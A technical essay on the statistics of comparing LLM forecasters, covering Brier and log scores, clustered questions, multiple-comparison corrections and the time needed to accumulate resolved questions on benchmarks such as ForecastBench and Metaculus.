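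Researchers commonly clip forecasts to avoid infinite scores, which means replacing any probability below a floor with the floor. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) clipped probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the loss at 6.9. They acknowledge that this punishes overconfidence less than the plain log score does.

Clipping both ends leaves the score proper, but no longer strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.01% still gets the best expected score by answering 0.01%, but any other answer up to 0.1% gets the same score. The clipped score therefore can't distinguish a model that correctly gives 0.01% to a set of events from one that gives them 0.1%.

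A slightly different method does make the score improper. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a replay benchmark for forecasting agents, applies a floor of 0.1% to the probability given to the actual outcome when it calculates an agent's edge over the market. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who answers 0% loses 6.9 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Anyone who believes the probability is below about 0.27% therefore gets a better expected score by answering 0% than by giving their true estimate. The gain is at most 0.001 per question, so it matters only when the models' scores are very close and many of the events are very unlikely.

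Mistakes in the recorded outcomes also distort the log score. Paleka and colleagues assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each recorded outcome has the same chance of being wrong. They prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can then improve its expected log score by never giving extreme forecasts. If 5% of recorded outcomes are wrong, the best limits for its forecasts are about 9% and 91%, and staying within them improves the expected score by 0.005. They cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated system that resolved questions by searching the web.

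The effect is much larger for very unlikely events. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster who gives the correct probability of 0.1% does worse than one who allows for the errors and answers 5.1%, by 0.15 in log score but only 0.0025 in Brier score. A benchmark that uses the log score may therefore reward caution rather than accuracy if its outcomes are unreliable.

### When the two scores rank models differently

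The Brier and log scores are both proper, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect models is better. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, shows that two forecasts with equal errors in opposite directions have the same expected Brier score, while the log score favours the less confident one. He proves that a less confident forecast can have a better expected log score even if its error is somewhat larger.

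Suppose that a set of events each have a 90% chance of happening. Model A answers 97% and model B answers 82%.

| Model | Error | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (97%) | +0.07 | 0.0949 | 0.378 |
| B (82%) | −0.08 | 0.0964 | 0.350 |

Model A is better by Brier score and Model B is better by log score. More questions would not change this, because the true rate at which the events happen is between 89.5% and 91.4%. A gets the better Brier score if the rate is above 89.5%, but it gets the better log score only if the rate is above 91.4%.

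Turtel and colleagues found a reversal of this kind between real models. They trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast, rewarding each copy with a different proper score, and tested them on 965 new questions. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score (0.1648, against 0.1653 for the copy trained on the log score), while the log-trained copy had the best log score (0.513 against 0.519). One would expect this reversal from the training, but it could also be chance. Even if the two copies' forecasts differed by only 0.03, the minimum detectable difference in Brier score with 965 questions would be about 0.003, six times the observed gap.

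The Brier and log scores also weight skills differently. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster answers every rare-event question perfectly but answers 50% to the others, for a Brier score of 0.125. Another answers 5% to every rare-event question but improves its Brier score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an overall score of about 0.10. If the second forecaster achieves this improvement with calibrated forecasts of 82% or 18%, the two forecasters' log scores are almost level, at 0.347 and 0.338.

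### Rare events

Earthquake forecasters have studied the choice of score for events much rarer than those in most AI benchmarks. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasts for a map of 10,000 cells, each with the same small probability of an earthquake. One forecast gives every cell a probability of 0.1%, and the other gives a third of that. The paper calculates how often a 95% confidence interval for the score difference would lie entirely on the correct side of zero.

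| True probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21% | 30% |
| 0.033% | 15% | 15% |

The log score has an advantage over the Brier score only when the higher forecast is right. When all the cells have the same probability, both scores depend only on how many earthquakes occur. The higher forecast gets the better log score if at least 12 occur, but it needs at least 13 to get the better Brier score. Neither score has much power, because 10,000 cells with a probability of 0.1% produce only about ten earthquakes.

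The usual margins of error can also fail for such events. Serafini and colleagues simulated earthquakes from a real forecast for Italy, with 8,993 cells of varying probability. Standard 95% intervals for the log score contained the true difference in score between 88% and 96% of the time, depending on the forecasts compared. They judged this acceptable, but found the intervals for the Brier score unreliable, sometimes too narrow and sometimes too wide. The sample-size formulas in this section and the previous one rely on the same normal approximation, so they are not safe for question sets made up mostly of very unlikely events.

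The scores also differ greatly for a forecast of zero. If the true probability is 0.1%, answering 0% gives a better expected Brier score than answering 0.21%, but an infinitely bad expected log score. *The problem with the Brier score* uses a simple example to argue that meteorologists should replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood, though it relies on its author's intuition to decide which forecast is the wrong choice. Serafini and colleagues instead base the choice of score on how the forecasts will be used. They suggest the log score for public earthquake alarms, where false confidence can lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

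A general comparison of AI models has no single intended use that would determine which score to choose. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores and a measure of calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. An evaluator who reports both scores should still name one as the main test before the outcomes are known, because choosing afterwards makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance.

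## Related questions and repeated comparisons

The sample sizes calculated so far apply to comparisons of two models on independent questions. In real benchmarks, many questions share an event or a date, and these provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Leaderboards also compare many models at once, so some gaps will look significant by chance.

### Where related questions come from

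Prediction markets often offer several bets on one event. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) lists 32 Polymarket markets that arose from eight cases, including 12 markets about the United States and Venezuela and six about the United States and Iran. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives an example from economics, in which one published figure decides separate questions about whether inflation will be below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%.

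In ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues asked each model to forecast every dataset question at eight horizons. For each pair of combined questions, they asked for four probabilities: that both events would happen, that neither would, that only the first would, and that only the second would. A round of 1,000 questions therefore produced about 11,250 forecasts from each model. All of them were due on the same day, so a market crash the following week could affect hundreds of outcomes together.

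Questions about the same share price at different horizons tend to have the same answer, even without a crash. Suppose that the price is equally likely to rise or fall each day, and a benchmark asks whether it will be higher than today after 90 days and after 180 days. The two answers will agree about 75% of the time, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

### The effective number of questions

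Suppose that n questions fall into clusters of m, and that the paired differences on any two questions in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ. If one paired difference has variance σ², the total over a cluster has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Adding up the n/m clusters, which are independent of one another, and dividing by n² gives

variance of the average difference = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

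Survey statisticians call the last factor the design effect. Dividing by it gives the effective number of questions, which is how many independent questions would carry as much information:

effective number = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 questions in clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.2 within clusters, the design effect is 2.8, so the questions provide about as much information as 357 independent ones. For two models with a disagreement of 0.10, this raises the minimum detectable difference in Brier score from 0.009 to 0.015.

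Adding more questions about the same events helps much less than adding new events:

| Clusters | Questions per cluster | Questions | Effective number (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 417 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 481 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 714 |

With 100 clusters, the effective number always stays below 500, the number of clusters divided by ρ. Weak correlations also matter if the clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that clusters of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 reduce the effective number to 29% of the total.

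The formula assumes clusters of equal size. When sizes differ, cluster size should be averaged over questions rather than over clusters. Suppose that 50 of 100 questions are about one election and the other 50 are about unrelated events. Averaged over questions, the cluster size is 25.5, which gives an effective number of only 17. Averaged over clusters, it is about two, which would give 83.

### Correlated outcomes and correlated differences

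The correlation in the formula is between the paired differences, and it can be very different from the correlation between the outcomes. Luck enters a paired difference only through −2X(q′ − q), where X is the outcome and q and q′ are the two models' forecasts. For two questions, the covariance due to luck is therefore

4(q′₁ − q₁)(q′₂ − q₂) × covariance of the two outcomes.

If the models agree on either question, the covariance is zero, however closely the outcomes are related. If they disagree on both, the covariance also depends on the direction of each disagreement.

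In a two-candidate election, the outcomes of the questions "Will Smith win?" and "Will Jones win?" have a correlation of −1. But if each model's two forecasts add up to 100%, the paired difference is the same on both questions, so ρ is 1 and the second question adds no information. If ten questions about a war will all resolve the same way, and model B is ten percentage points above model A on five of them and ten points below on the other five, the luck cancels out completely. The evaluator then learns more from these ten questions than from ten unrelated ones.

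Models usually disagree in a consistent direction about one event, so such cancellation is probably uncommon. In the share price example, suppose B is more optimistic than A by the same amount at 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, the horizons used in the early ForecastBench results. The average correlation between the differences is then 0.30, and the four forecasts provide about as much information as two independent ones.

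Paired differences can also be correlated when the outcomes are unrelated, because one model may be better at a whole subject. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* measures this on MMLU-Pro, an exam with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For most pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten, the correlation within subjects was 0.001 or less. For the models ranked fourth and fifth it was 0.036. With about 859 questions per subject, this raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621, more than the exam has. The exam was too small for four of the nine neighbouring pairs before accounting for correlation within subjects, and for six after.

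That count depends on how the analyst defines a cluster. It was five when the analysis split each subject in half, and nine when it grouped the questions by difficulty. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues, who argue that the choice should depend on how the data were sampled, and that correlation alone is not a reason to cluster. An examiner who will always test the same 14 subjects can ignore the variation between them. A forecasting evaluator usually wants to know how models will do on future wars and elections, so the events in the benchmark are a sample and the evaluator should cluster by event.

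### Clustered standard errors

In practice an evaluator does not need to know ρ. The ordinary standard error squares each question's deviation from the average difference and adds up the squares. A clustered standard error first adds up the deviations within each cluster and then squares the totals:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ over clusters of (sum of deviations in the cluster)²).

Totals are larger when the deviations have the same sign than when they cancel. The evaluator can instead use a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters rather than single questions.

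Miller reports both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The last column follows from the ratio of the two errors.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
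| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,800 |

These errors apply to one model's average score. The loss should usually be smaller for a paired comparison, because the effect of a passage that is hard for both models largely cancels out.

Clustering is also used for forecasts. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested whether adding language models' forecasts to those of markets, crowds and statistical models makes them more accurate. Their 4,974 questions belonged to 4,119 events or series, which they resampled 10,000 times to calculate the standard error. They report only the clustered error, so it is unknown how much clustering increased it, but the increase is probably small with so few questions per event.

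Tiwari and colleagues also used events as the unit in their power calculation. They needed about 1,800 new events to confirm the 0.0025 improvement in Brier score they had found. Their final test, with 1,173 questions about 947 events, showed a similar improvement of 0.0023, but the 95% interval included zero.

A question can belong to more than one cluster. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) uses repeated observations of the same markets, so it resamples whole markets in one analysis and whole time points in another. The second analysis allows for shocks that move many markets at once. A ForecastBench evaluator could likewise resample whole events in one analysis and whole forecasting dates in another.

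Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as a common minimum. For smaller evaluations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly. But no method can measure the variation between clusters from only one cluster. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks that take all their problems of one kind from the same source.

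### 4,494 predictions about one World Cup

In *WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), six models predicted the 2026 football World Cup. Before each of the 104 matches, every model answered seven questions, including who would win, whether there would be more than two goals, and the exact score. Each model also made 21 predictions about the tournament as a whole. The models chose single answers for points instead of giving probabilities, but the same statistical problem arises.

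Of the 4,494 predictions, a comparison of two models uses only 749 from each, and 728 of these are about 104 matches. Each match decides seven of a model's answers. The models had to make all seven consistent with the score they predicted, so one misjudgement could make most of them wrong.

The researchers therefore resampled whole matches. Claude Opus 4.8 finished first with 897 points, but came first in only 53.6% of the resampled tournaments. On the match questions, it led GPT-5.5 by 22 points, with a 95% interval from −49 to +94. If the true lead per match equaled the observed one, detecting it with 80% power would take about 2,200 matches, or more than 21 World Cups. Even Claude's 69-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest scorer on the match questions, had an interval that included zero (−6 to +148).

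Redrawing matches leaves some dependence. The finalists each played eight matches, so a model that misjudged one of these teams could lose points repeatedly. The intervals also cannot show how much the ranking would vary between tournaments, because there was only one.

### Nine models make 36 pairs

The World Cup researchers also scored the same answers in five ways, and three different models came first, depending on the method. An evaluator who chooses the scoring method after seeing the results has five chances to find a favourable result. A leaderboard gives many more chances, because k models form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 pairs for the nine models in FutureSearch's comparison.

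If all nine models were equally good, an average of 1.8 of the 36 pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. If their scores were also equally noisy and equally correlated, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 57%. Retesting the same pairs every night as new outcomes arrive would raise that chance further.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 36 pairs, a p-value must be below 0.14%, and a gap must exceed 3.20 standard errors instead of 1.96. Keeping 80% power takes about 2.1 times as many questions. Detecting a gap of 0.01 between models that disagree by 0.10 then takes about 1,630 questions instead of 785, or about 4,600 if the questions come in clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.2.

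The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false result, which is stricter than many readers of a leaderboard need. False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of false results among those called significant. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 5%/36, the second smallest with 2 × 5%/36, and so on.
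3. Find the last p-value that is below its limit, and call that result and all those before it significant.

If many models really differ, the limits become almost as lenient as that of an uncorrected test. With 22 significant pairs out of 36, the cut-off would be about 3.1%. If only one pair differs, its p-value has to meet the same 0.14% limit as under Bonferroni. The procedure's guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, but tests of pairs that share a model do not always meet these conditions.

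The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore tests all pairs of models and applies the correction before it returns any result. Someone who decides in advance to test only whether a new model beats its predecessor makes a single comparison and needs no correction.

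### 527 entries against the market price

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the Brier score of each of 527 ForecastBench entries with that of the market price on the same questions. Each entry had at least 50 resolved market questions by 11 August 2026. With the false-discovery rate controlled at 5%, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

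Without correction, 437 entries were significantly worse, compared with 442 after correction. A correction doesn't usually increase the number, but this one probably did because the corrected test was one-sided. With 442 discoveries, its cut-off would be 4.2%, while the uncorrected 95% intervals left only 2.5% on each side.

Two entries were significantly better than the market before correction. Cassi, an AI system, beat it by 0.022 (p = 0.004), and the median superforecaster forecast beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus points out that 90 of the 527 entries were not significantly worse than the market. If all 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two would appear significantly better by chance. An entry would have needed a p-value below 0.000095 to remain significant on its own after correction.

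Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are still fair for the superforecasters and Cassi, because other people had already singled them out. This argument is good in the case of the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench recruited as a human benchmark before the outcomes were known. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted Cassi for its high score on the same leaderboard. That choice therefore depended partly on the luck that the test is meant to rule out.

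The 442 poor results come from a test against the price on the day the forecasts were due. Dominus describes these entries as worse than the price they were shown, but ForecastBench had shown participants a price from ten days earlier. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the earlier one. An entry that copied the price it was given would therefore have tended to lose this test.

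The bootstrap also resampled individual questions instead of clusters of related ones. If several questions concern the same event, the intervals are probably too narrow. Some of the 442 results would then be less certain, and the two favourable ones even weaker.

### Aldous's paradox

When there are many contestants, the winner may be far from the most accurate forecaster. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The best contestant knew every probability exactly. Each of the others missed by a fixed amount, up or down at random, and this amount rose evenly from one contestant to the next, reaching 30 percentage points for the worst. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

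This was not apparent in comparisons between two contestants, where a contestant whose errors were five percentage points smaller than the opponent's won about 75% of the time.

The paradox arises because the best contestants give almost identical forecasts and so get almost identical scores. Less accurate contestants score worse on average, but luck affects each one separately. Suppose all 100 events have even odds. A perfect forecaster's squared errors always add up to 25. A contestant whose forecasts are all off by 20 percentage points has an expected total of 29, with a standard deviation of 2. Among a few hundred such contestants, one or two will probably be lucky enough to finish three standard deviations better than expected, at about 23.

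The effect depends on who takes part. When Aldous removed the most accurate contestants, so that errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters won more often than worse ones, but the very best still won less often than one might expect.

The simulation also assumes that contestants' errors are independent of one another. Aldous doubts that this is realistic, because people who judge the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. The opposite extreme is easy to calculate. Suppose that on each question all 300 contestants err in the same direction and differ only in how far. A contestant with error s then has a total score that differs from the perfect forecaster's by

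100s² − 2sL,

where L measures how far the outcomes happened to fall in the direction of the shared errors. In half of all tournaments L is negative and the perfect forecaster wins. Otherwise the winner is the contestant whose error is closest to L/100. With Aldous's questions, this quantity has a standard deviation of 0.041, so the winner would be among the 41 most accurate contestants about 84% of the time.

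Language models fall between the two extremes. In *WorldCup Arena* the models agreed on the outcome of 76% of matches. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of five forecasts from their five models. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the combination's score by less than 0.1 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100, so each could largely replace the other. Excluding Grok 4 lowered it by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. These figures have no margins of error, but they suggest that only some of the models make nearly the same mistakes.

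Aldous's paradox should therefore be weaker among language models than in his simulation. It matters most for models whose forecasts differ from the rest, because their relative scores depend more on luck. These models are more likely to finish first without being the best, or last without being the worst.

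## How fast resolved questions accumulate

The earlier calculations give the number of resolved questions a comparison needs. The time it takes to collect them depends on how many questions the evaluator asks each day and how long those questions take to resolve.

### The resolved stock

Suppose that an evaluator puts a(s) questions to both models on day s, and that a share F(u) of any day's questions have resolved u days later. The number resolved by day t is

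R(t) = Σ a(s) × F(t − s),

summed over all asking dates up to day t.

For example, suppose a benchmark adds 36 questions a day, about ForecastBench's rate of 500 every two weeks. A third of them resolve after 7 days, a third after 30 and a third after 90. By day 50, the 7-day questions from the first 43 days and the 30-day questions from the first 20 days have resolved, for a total of 12 × 43 + 12 × 20 = 756.

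| Day | Asked | 7-day resolved | 30-day resolved | 90-day resolved | Total resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 360 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 50 | 1,800 | 516 | 240 | 0 | 756 |
| 90 | 3,240 | 996 | 720 | 0 | 1,716 |
| 120 | 4,320 | 1,356 | 1,080 | 360 | 2,796 |

After day 90, the number of resolved questions grows by 36 a day, the same rate at which the evaluator asks them, but it stays 1,524 below the number asked. This gap equals the asking rate multiplied by the average resolution delay, about 42 days here.

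The next table shows when the number of resolved questions reaches the sample sizes calculated earlier for a two-sided test with 80% power, assuming independent questions near even odds.

| True gap in Brier score | Disagreement 0.10 | Disagreement 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | day 24 | day 37 |
| 0.01 | day 52 | day 92 |
| 0.004 | day 179 | day 349 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions but does not quadruple the wait, because the stock grows slowly at first and faster later.

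An evaluator who wants results sooner can ask more questions at the start. If the evaluator asked the first 50 days' 1,800 questions on a single day, 600 would resolve within a week and 1,200 within a month. But the questions would share a forecasting date, so a single shock could affect many of them.

### ForecastBench's ten days and fifty days

ForecastBench gives a new model a provisional rank once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, which typically takes about ten days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A round contains 250 dataset questions and the shortest horizon is a week, so this rank is probably based almost entirely on one-week forecasts from a single round. With a disagreement of 0.10, the minimum detectable difference for 225 questions is 0.019.

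A model enters the full ranking 50 days after its first round. In Bastani and colleagues' example, GPT-5 first took part in the round of 31 August 2025 and was due on the leaderboard on 20 October. Four fortnightly rounds fell within that period. By then, the 7-day forecasts from all four rounds and the 30-day forecasts from the first two had come due. If every dataset question had both horizons, that makes 1,500 forecasts on only 1,000 questions.

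Market questions take much longer. Dominus counts 90 of them in the set that superforecasters answered in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 had resolved, the most recent in July 2026. ForecastBench averages the market and dataset scores, so these 57 questions count as much toward the superforecasters' overall score as their 521 resolved dataset questions. If both kinds of question were equally noisy, the margin of error from all 578 would be about as large as from 200 equally weighted questions. A model that has just completed its 50 days has the same imbalance. Until its open market questions resolve, its score on them measures only how closely it agrees with the crowd.

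The 50-day wait is based on an analysis of how stable the rankings are. In Dominus's summary, the correlation between rankings on market questions levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the top quarter stay there after 50 days. The summary does not specify which rankings were correlated, but presumably each model's early rank was compared with its later one.

On that reading, a correlation of 0.85 among 100 models means a model typically moves about 16 places between the two dates. After the plateau, further waiting doesn't bring the rankings much closer together. Of the 25 models in the top quarter, 17 or 18 would still be there later, compared with about six if places were assigned at random. The retention figure adds little information beyond the correlation, because if scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 implies that 68% to 77% of the top quarter stay.

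### Stable rankings and correct ones

Rankings can be stable without being correct, partly because a later ranking usually includes the questions used in the earlier one. Suppose all the models are equally accurate, so their scores differ only by luck. In the example with 36 questions a day, their scores on day 50 and day 90 would still have a correlation of √(756/1,716), or 0.66, because they share 756 questions.

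Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, avoided this overlap by randomly splitting the questions in half and ranking the ForecastBench entries on each half. Over 25 rounds, the two rankings by Brier score had an average correlation of 0.87. But Vaticinus Research concludes that such a ranking mostly reflects how well each model copied the market price. Copying works equally well on both halves, so the rankings agree without showing which model forecasts better.

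The entries also varied widely, covering many companies' models, each with several prompts, some of which supplied the market price. Telling strong entries from weak ones is much easier than distinguishing entries with similar scores. If the entries' true Brier scores had a standard deviation of 0.03, a correlation of 0.87 would still allow noise of about 0.012 in each half's scores, three times a true gap of 0.004.

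In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the provisional leaderboard. By 13 April, after more questions had resolved, only one did. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* attributes the reversal to noise in a small sample. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in that conclusion, but noise in a set of 225 questions could easily produce such a reversal. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported 17 entries above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard and described early ranks as robust, citing its stability analysis. Both organizations can be right, because a ranking can keep its general order while models that score close to the superforecasters move above or below them.

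### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus asks fewer questions and writes many of them by hand. It ran its AI tournaments quarterly from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and now holds three seasons a year. A season has 300 to 500 questions (Metaculus, 2026).

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the season that ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026. Each week the organisers released a new set of questions, one every two hours, and closed each after 90 minutes. Of 327 questions, 30 were dropped because of problems with their resolution, leaving 297. Just over half of the original questions were yes-or-no, and the rest were numeric or multiple-choice. Metaculus gave some questions less weight because their outcomes were likely to be related.

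Most of the questions were due to resolve by 8 May, and the rest by the end of that month. A model that entered on the first day therefore had a nearly complete record of about 300 questions after four months, while the example with 36 questions a day reaches almost 2,800 resolved questions in the same time.

Ten professional forecasters answered a third of the questions, so the comparison between humans and bots uses even fewer. The table combines that season's result with the four quarterly results in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026). On a yes-or-no question, one point equals 0.01 in log score.

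| Season | Bot team's lead over professionals (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to +2.4 |

The last interval is less than half as wide as the one before, although the number of shared questions hardly changed (93 and 99). The intervals imply that the standard deviation of the paired difference fell from about 42 points to 18, presumably because the two teams' forecasts had become more alike. This reduced the margin of error as much as asking five times as many questions would have.

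Even so, confirming a true gap of 1.25 points, the unrounded figure for spring 2026, would require about 1,650 shared questions. At about 100 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting them would take more than five years, and both teams would have changed many times by then.

Entrants may change their bots during a season, so one bot's score can cover several models. The 65 bots that Metaculus runs are more useful for comparing models, because they stay the same throughout and mostly differ only in the model or the search method. Among these, a bot built on GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points per question and one built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9. Metaculus considers this lead too small to call GPT-5.1 the best.

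To get results sooner, Metaculus runs MiniBench, a series of two-week tournaments with about 60 questions each. Software writes and resolves all the questions, and Metaculus' *MiniBench* acknowledges some loss of question quality. With a disagreement of 0.10, the smallest gap in Brier score that 60 yes-or-no questions near even odds can detect is 0.036. A bot maker can use one tournament to find a serious bug, but detecting a gap of 0.01 would take 785 questions, or about 13 tournaments over half a year.

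### Writing questions automatically

Templates can produce any number of dataset questions, but many of these are closely related. Questions about one-off events used to need human authors. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe a system at FutureSearch in which language models do this work with the help of web searches:

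1. The system starts from 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles, and an AI agent proposes up to seven questions about each.
2. A second agent adds precise rules for deciding the answer.
3. Further agents check whether each question is worth asking, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. Only questions with the top rating on all three pass.
4. The system removes duplicates.

This process turned 14,073 draft questions into 1,499 final ones. One final question was whether Bulgaria would have at least eight new F-16s in the country by the end of 2025, and another was whether American health authorities would report at least 2,000 measles cases that year.

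An expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions at random and found three that should have been annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were valid, with a 95% interval of roughly 92% to 99%. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions in the past. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 questions and rejected 8% as flawed and 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

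The questions were also more diverse than those from templates. Of random pairs from the same topic, 70% concerned completely different events and 2% were very similar. Weak correlations could still matter because many questions shared a topic, with 121 about diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 337 about regulation and policy. If the paired differences within each of the 12 topics had a correlation of only 0.01, the effective number of questions would fall from 1,499 to about 540.

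Five combinations of models then answered the questions. One model searched for evidence and the same or another model turned it into a probability.

| Forecasting model | Research by | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 | 0.123 to 0.146 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.141 to 0.157 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 | 0.146 to 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.155 to 0.176 |
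| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 | 0.168 to 0.191 |

The intervals for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini overlap widely, but when Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, GPT-5 scored better in 99.1% of samples. This implies that the difference of 0.006 has a standard error of about 0.0025. This small difference was easy to detect partly because both models worked from the same research, which probably kept their forecasts similar.

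A second experiment had less power. On 500 of the questions, researching several related sub-questions first improved Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.141 to 0.132. The paper's abstract calls the improvement significant, but the new method scored better in only 94.4% of redrawn samples, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.11. The sub-question research was also done two days after the original research, which may have improved the score slightly. If the true improvement was 0.009, detecting it with 80% power would have required about 1,550 questions, slightly more than the whole set.

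The system wrote the questions in six days, from 27 September to 2 October 2025, at about 250 a day, or seven times ForecastBench's rate. But writing them faster did not shorten the wait for results, because the questions were designed to resolve between mid-October and the end of December. The team resolved them in mid-January, 12 weeks after most of the research.

### The effect of wrong resolutions

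Resolving questions also takes a lot of work. The expert who checked the 100 questions took an average of 13 minutes on each, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. The system instead used three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 also answered the 131 questions on which those three disagreed.

The expert found four errors in the 100 resolutions. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and two questions should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 5%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

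Such errors can do more harm than an equal number of missing questions, because they can favour the wrong model. If a share ε of outcomes are recorded wrongly at random, an event with true probability p is recorded as happening with probability

p + ε(1 − 2p).

These errors in the record move every probability towards 50%, which makes confident forecasts look worse than they are. They can therefore favour cautious forecasts under both the Brier score and the log score.

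Suppose each event in a set has a 95% chance of happening. Model A correctly forecasts 95% for each event, while model B is too cautious and forecasts 90%. The table shows how much better A's expected score is than B's. A negative number means A's score is worse.

| Outcomes recorded wrongly | Recorded as happening | A's lead, Brier score | A's lead, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 0.0025 | 0.017 |
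| 2% | 93.2% | 0.0007 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 90.5% | −0.0020 | −0.017 |

The Brier ranking reverses when more than about 2.8% of outcomes are wrong. In the expert's sample of 100, two of the four errors were wrong yes-or-no outcomes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 7%. The sample therefore can't show whether the system is accurate enough for this comparison.

Asking more questions doesn't remove the bias. About 600 questions would give 80% power to show that A is better if all outcomes were correct, but with 5% of outcomes wrong, about 1,700 questions would give the same power to conclude, wrongly, that B is better. For events near even odds, random errors barely change the recorded probability, so they mainly weaken the evidence.

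Some resolution errors are systematic. Bosse and colleagues report that the Gemini agents wrongly resolved a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. Answering it required searching a database, and the agents tended to treat a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. Such errors turn "yes" into "no" and favour low forecasts, even those that are too low. If each event in a set has a 10% chance and the resolver misses a fifth of those that happen, about 8% will be recorded as happening, and a model that answers 7% will score better than one that correctly answers 10%.

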